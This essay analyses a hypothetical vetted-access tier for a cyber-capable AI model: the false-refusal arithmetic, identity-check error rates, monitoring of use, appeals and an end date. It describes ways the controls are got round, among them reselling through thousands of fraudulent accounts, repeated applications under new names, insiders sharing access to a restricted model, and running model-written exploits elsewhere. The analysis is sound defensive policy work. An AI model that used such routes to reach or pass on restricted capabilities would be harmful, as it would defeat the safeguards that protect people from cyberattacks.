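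The permission check stops the model from carrying out an attack itself, but a user can still copy an exploit the model has written and run it elsewhere. The developer needs other checks to catch misuse of the model's output.

### The arithmetic of the entry check

Assume that 50,000 people apply and 50 of them (0.1 percent) are malicious. If the check stops 90 percent of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2 percent of legitimate ones, it stops 45 malicious applicants and admits 5. It also refuses 999 of the 49,950 legitimate applicants, or about 22 for each malicious one it stops.

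In general, if *m* is the malicious share of applicants, *s* the share of them that the check stops and *f* the share of legitimate applicants it refuses, then:

legitimate users refused per malicious user stopped = *f*(1 − *m*) / (*s* × *m*)

If only 0.01 percent of applicants are malicious, the same check refuses about 222 legitimate applicants for each malicious one it stops. The check is as accurate as before and still refuses about 1,000 legitimate applicants, but only 5 applicants are malicious.

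Whether 22 or 222 wrongful refusals for each malicious user stopped is too many depends on the harm that user would do. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs $5,000 in lost defensive work. Stopping one malicious user then costs about $111,000 at the higher malicious share and $1.1 million at the lower one. The check is worthwhile only if it prevents more damage than that, not counting damage the user could still do with other tools.

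Even at the higher share, 96 percent of the people refused are legitimate. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence of bad intent, and the developer should not pass refused applicants' names to other companies as suspects.

### How realistic the error rates are

The assumed 2 percent is optimistic for an online identity check. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five products on 3,991 people, who photographed their identity cards and themselves with their own phones. The best product wrongly rejected 10.5 percent of genuine users, three others rejected 14 to 16 percent, and the worst rejected 53.1 percent. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average.

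At a false rejection rate of 10.5 percent, the invented tier would refuse 5,245 legitimate applicants, or 117 for each malicious one stopped. The researchers did not tell participants whether they had passed, so the results do not show how many would have passed on a second try. They also leave out people who gave up partway, which may make the products look better than they are. To lower the false rejection rate to 2 percent, second tries and human review would have to reverse about four in five of the wrongful rejections.

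*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of having an expert check a DNA customer at $14.04, or about 16 minutes' work at the paper's hourly rate. Checking 50,000 applicants that way would take 13,000 hours, or 37 weeks for ten reviewers working an assumed 35 hours a week. When an AI system gathered the facts and a person made the decision, the cost fell to $1.18 per customer, which would be $59,000 for all the applicants. Neither figure includes writing to applicants for more documents.

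The evidence that vetting can stop 90 percent of malicious applicants is weaker still. Fatima and colleagues did not report how much fraud the products caught. In the study by Acelas and colleagues, experts gave the right verdict on questions such as where a customer worked 89.0 percent of the time, compared with 90.2 percent for the best AI system. But the study used only 41 customer profiles, all of real researchers, so it does not measure how well either would catch an impostor.

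Tests with false customers are more discouraging. With the FBI's approval, the biologist Kevin Esvelt's team used a pseudonym and a false affiliation to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA companies. Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that 36 shipped the DNA. In an earlier experiment, researchers using 21 email aliases asked 3,700 firms that set up companies what identity documents they required. BYU News reports that half of the replies fell short of legal requirements. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that the same researchers later approached thousands of banks and other intermediaries and found that these institutions still accepted customers who posed a high risk of financial crime.

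Many of those companies had little reason to check carefully, so a motivated AI developer could do better. But 90 percent is a target, and the developer has to test whether the check meets it. If the check stops only half of the malicious applicants, 25 get in and the ratio rises to 40.

### Adding a check on use

A second check is to monitor what approved users do. We assume this catches 80 percent of the malicious users who got in and wrongly suspends 0.5 percent of legitimate ones. The last row of the table combines monitoring with a lighter entry check, which we assume stops 60 percent of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 0.5 percent of legitimate ones.

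| Scheme | Malicious users stopped | Malicious users left | Legitimate users refused or suspended | Legitimate users per malicious one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict entry check alone | 45 | 5 | 999 | 22 |
| Strict entry check and use check | 49 | 1 | 1,244 | 25 |
| Lighter entry check and use check | 46 | 4 | 498 | 11 |

Under these assumptions, two moderate checks leave slightly fewer malicious users with access than one strict check does, and they wrongly exclude half as many legitimate users. The advantage shrinks if the same people can fool both checks. The use check also happens later, so a user it catches may already have obtained an exploit.

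The use check needs a lower error rate than the entry check because a smaller share of the users it screens are malicious. After strict entry screening, only about 1 user in 10,000 is malicious. At the entry check's 2 percent error rate, the use check would suspend 979 legitimate users to catch four malicious ones.

The more requests a tester makes, the more likely the filter is to flag at least one by mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags one request in 10,000 and a busy tester makes 2,000 requests a month. The chance of at least one false flag in a month is 1 − 0.9999^2000, or about 18 percent. If every flag led to a suspension, almost a fifth of such testers would be wrongly suspended each month.

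A flag should therefore have a mild, temporary effect. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, says that flagged requests are sent to an older model, GPT-5.2, and warns that this may happen to legitimate security work. The hypothetical tier also sends flagged requests to a weaker model, and only a human reviewer can suspend an account.

### Stolen, shared and repeated accounts

Screening applicants does not help if somebody else ends up using the account. If thieves take over 0.1 percent of the legitimate accounts, they control 49 accounts. Adding the 5 malicious applicants who got in gives 54 malicious users, more than the 50 who applied. The entry check's benefit disappears once thieves take about one account in 1,100, so the security key is worth the trouble.

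A security key does not stop an insider from sharing access. In April, people in a private Discord chat gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Fortune (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. A developer therefore needs to apply the tier's rules to its own staff and contractors as well as its customers.

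Resellers can share access on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Anthropic lists security research programmes among the most commonly exploited routes for setting up such accounts.

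A reseller can also keep applying under new names. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 52 percent after 7 attempts and 90 percent after 22. Honest applicants also need retries, because identity checks reject so many of them. The tier's operator therefore allows retries under the same name and looks for different names that share a device, payment card or document.

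### What to measure

The main measure is the number of attacks that investigators trace to the tier, along with the number of active users. Even if they trace none among 49,000 users, the rule of three leaves room for about three, and more if investigators miss some. The developer therefore needs measures of things that happen more often:

- Impostors caught. An outside group sends in 100 false applications (assumed). If the check stops 90, the true rate is probably between about 84 and 96 percent. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a project that used test customers with DNA companies in a similar way.
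- Tests without permission. Reviewers examine 400 random sessions a month (assumed) and count those in which the user attacked a system without its owner's agreement.
- Lost access. The developer publishes waiting times and refusal rates by country and size of organisation, and has a new reviewer reconsider 200 random refusals (assumed).
- Flaws fixed. A count of flaws found would reward users for adding to a list that nobody is working through.

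As a baseline, the developer should also record how often the model refuses defenders in the month before the tier opens.

### Appeals and rivals

Appeals will miss most wrongful refusals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but there were only 3.5 appeals per 100 bans. At that rate, only 35 of the invented tier's 999 wrongly refused applicants would appeal. Real testers would probably appeal more often, since many of the banned accounts may have been fakes whose owners had no case, but the tier would still need the random reviews of refusals.

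The volume can also grow quickly. A year earlier, Anthropic had banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). On its help page, the company promises a reply "as soon as we can". In the invented tier, the developer gives a written reason for each refusal, and a reviewer who did not make the first decision answers any appeal within five working days (assumed). An applicant who loses the appeal can go to an outside reviewer, whose decision binds the developer.

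The developer's competitors apply directly to the outside reviewer, and the developer's sales staff never see their applications. Once the reviewer approves a competitor, the developer has 31 days to grant access, the same time the CREATES Act gives a drug company to supply samples. The developer can limit the competitor's requests to prevent copying but cannot refuse access.

### Setting the end date

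In this example, the tier opens on 1 March 2027, and no other developer has released an equally capable model by then. If open-weight models catch up in 4 to 7 months, as AISI's recent measurements suggest, they will do so between 1 July and 1 October.

If approval takes two weeks and software makers need six weeks to fix a flaw (both assumed), defenders have only two to five months of that time to find flaws that makers can fix before attackers get the same help. With the 37-week queue, many applicants would still be waiting when the tier's advantage ran out.

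The first review is due on 1 June, a month before the earliest expected match. The developer runs the same tests on its own model and the best open-weight one, and scores flaw-finding and exploit-writing separately because exploit-writing may need to stay restricted longer. Kimi K3, for example, could not complete the hardest levels of AISI and CAISI's exploit test, according to The Decoder.

If an open-weight model reaches 90 percent of the developer's score on either ability (assumed), the developer opens that ability to everyone within 30 days. The comparison should include price, because a slightly weaker but cheaper model could suit attackers better if it lets them make many more attempts. In July, AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

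The tier ends on 1 October unless the developer publishes test results that justify an extension, which can last no more than three months (assumed). It ends sooner if a competitor offers the same abilities without vetting, because attackers will use the competitor's model instead. Screening by DNA companies also depends on what other companies do. The think tank IFP estimates that roughly 80 percent of commercial providers would have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully.

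### Early signs of failure

- The developer reports approvals and completed forms but publishes nothing on attacks, impostors caught or tests without permission.
- Applications arrive faster than reviewers can decide them, or the typical wait grows for two months in a row (assumed).
- A new login system or contractor locks out approved users, as happened with isotretinoin and clozapine in 2021. Existing approvals should stay valid for at least 14 days (assumed) if the database fails.
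- Nobody can name the test result or date that would end the tier, or a review date passes without a decision.
- Thousands of people have access and none has ever lost it.
- Refusals are concentrated among freelancers, small firms, applicants from particular countries or people with darker skin.
- Resellers advertise access, or one person's account is busy around the clock from several countries.
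- Rivals wait longer than other applicants with similar evidence.
- The developer changes how it counts something soon after a bad result.
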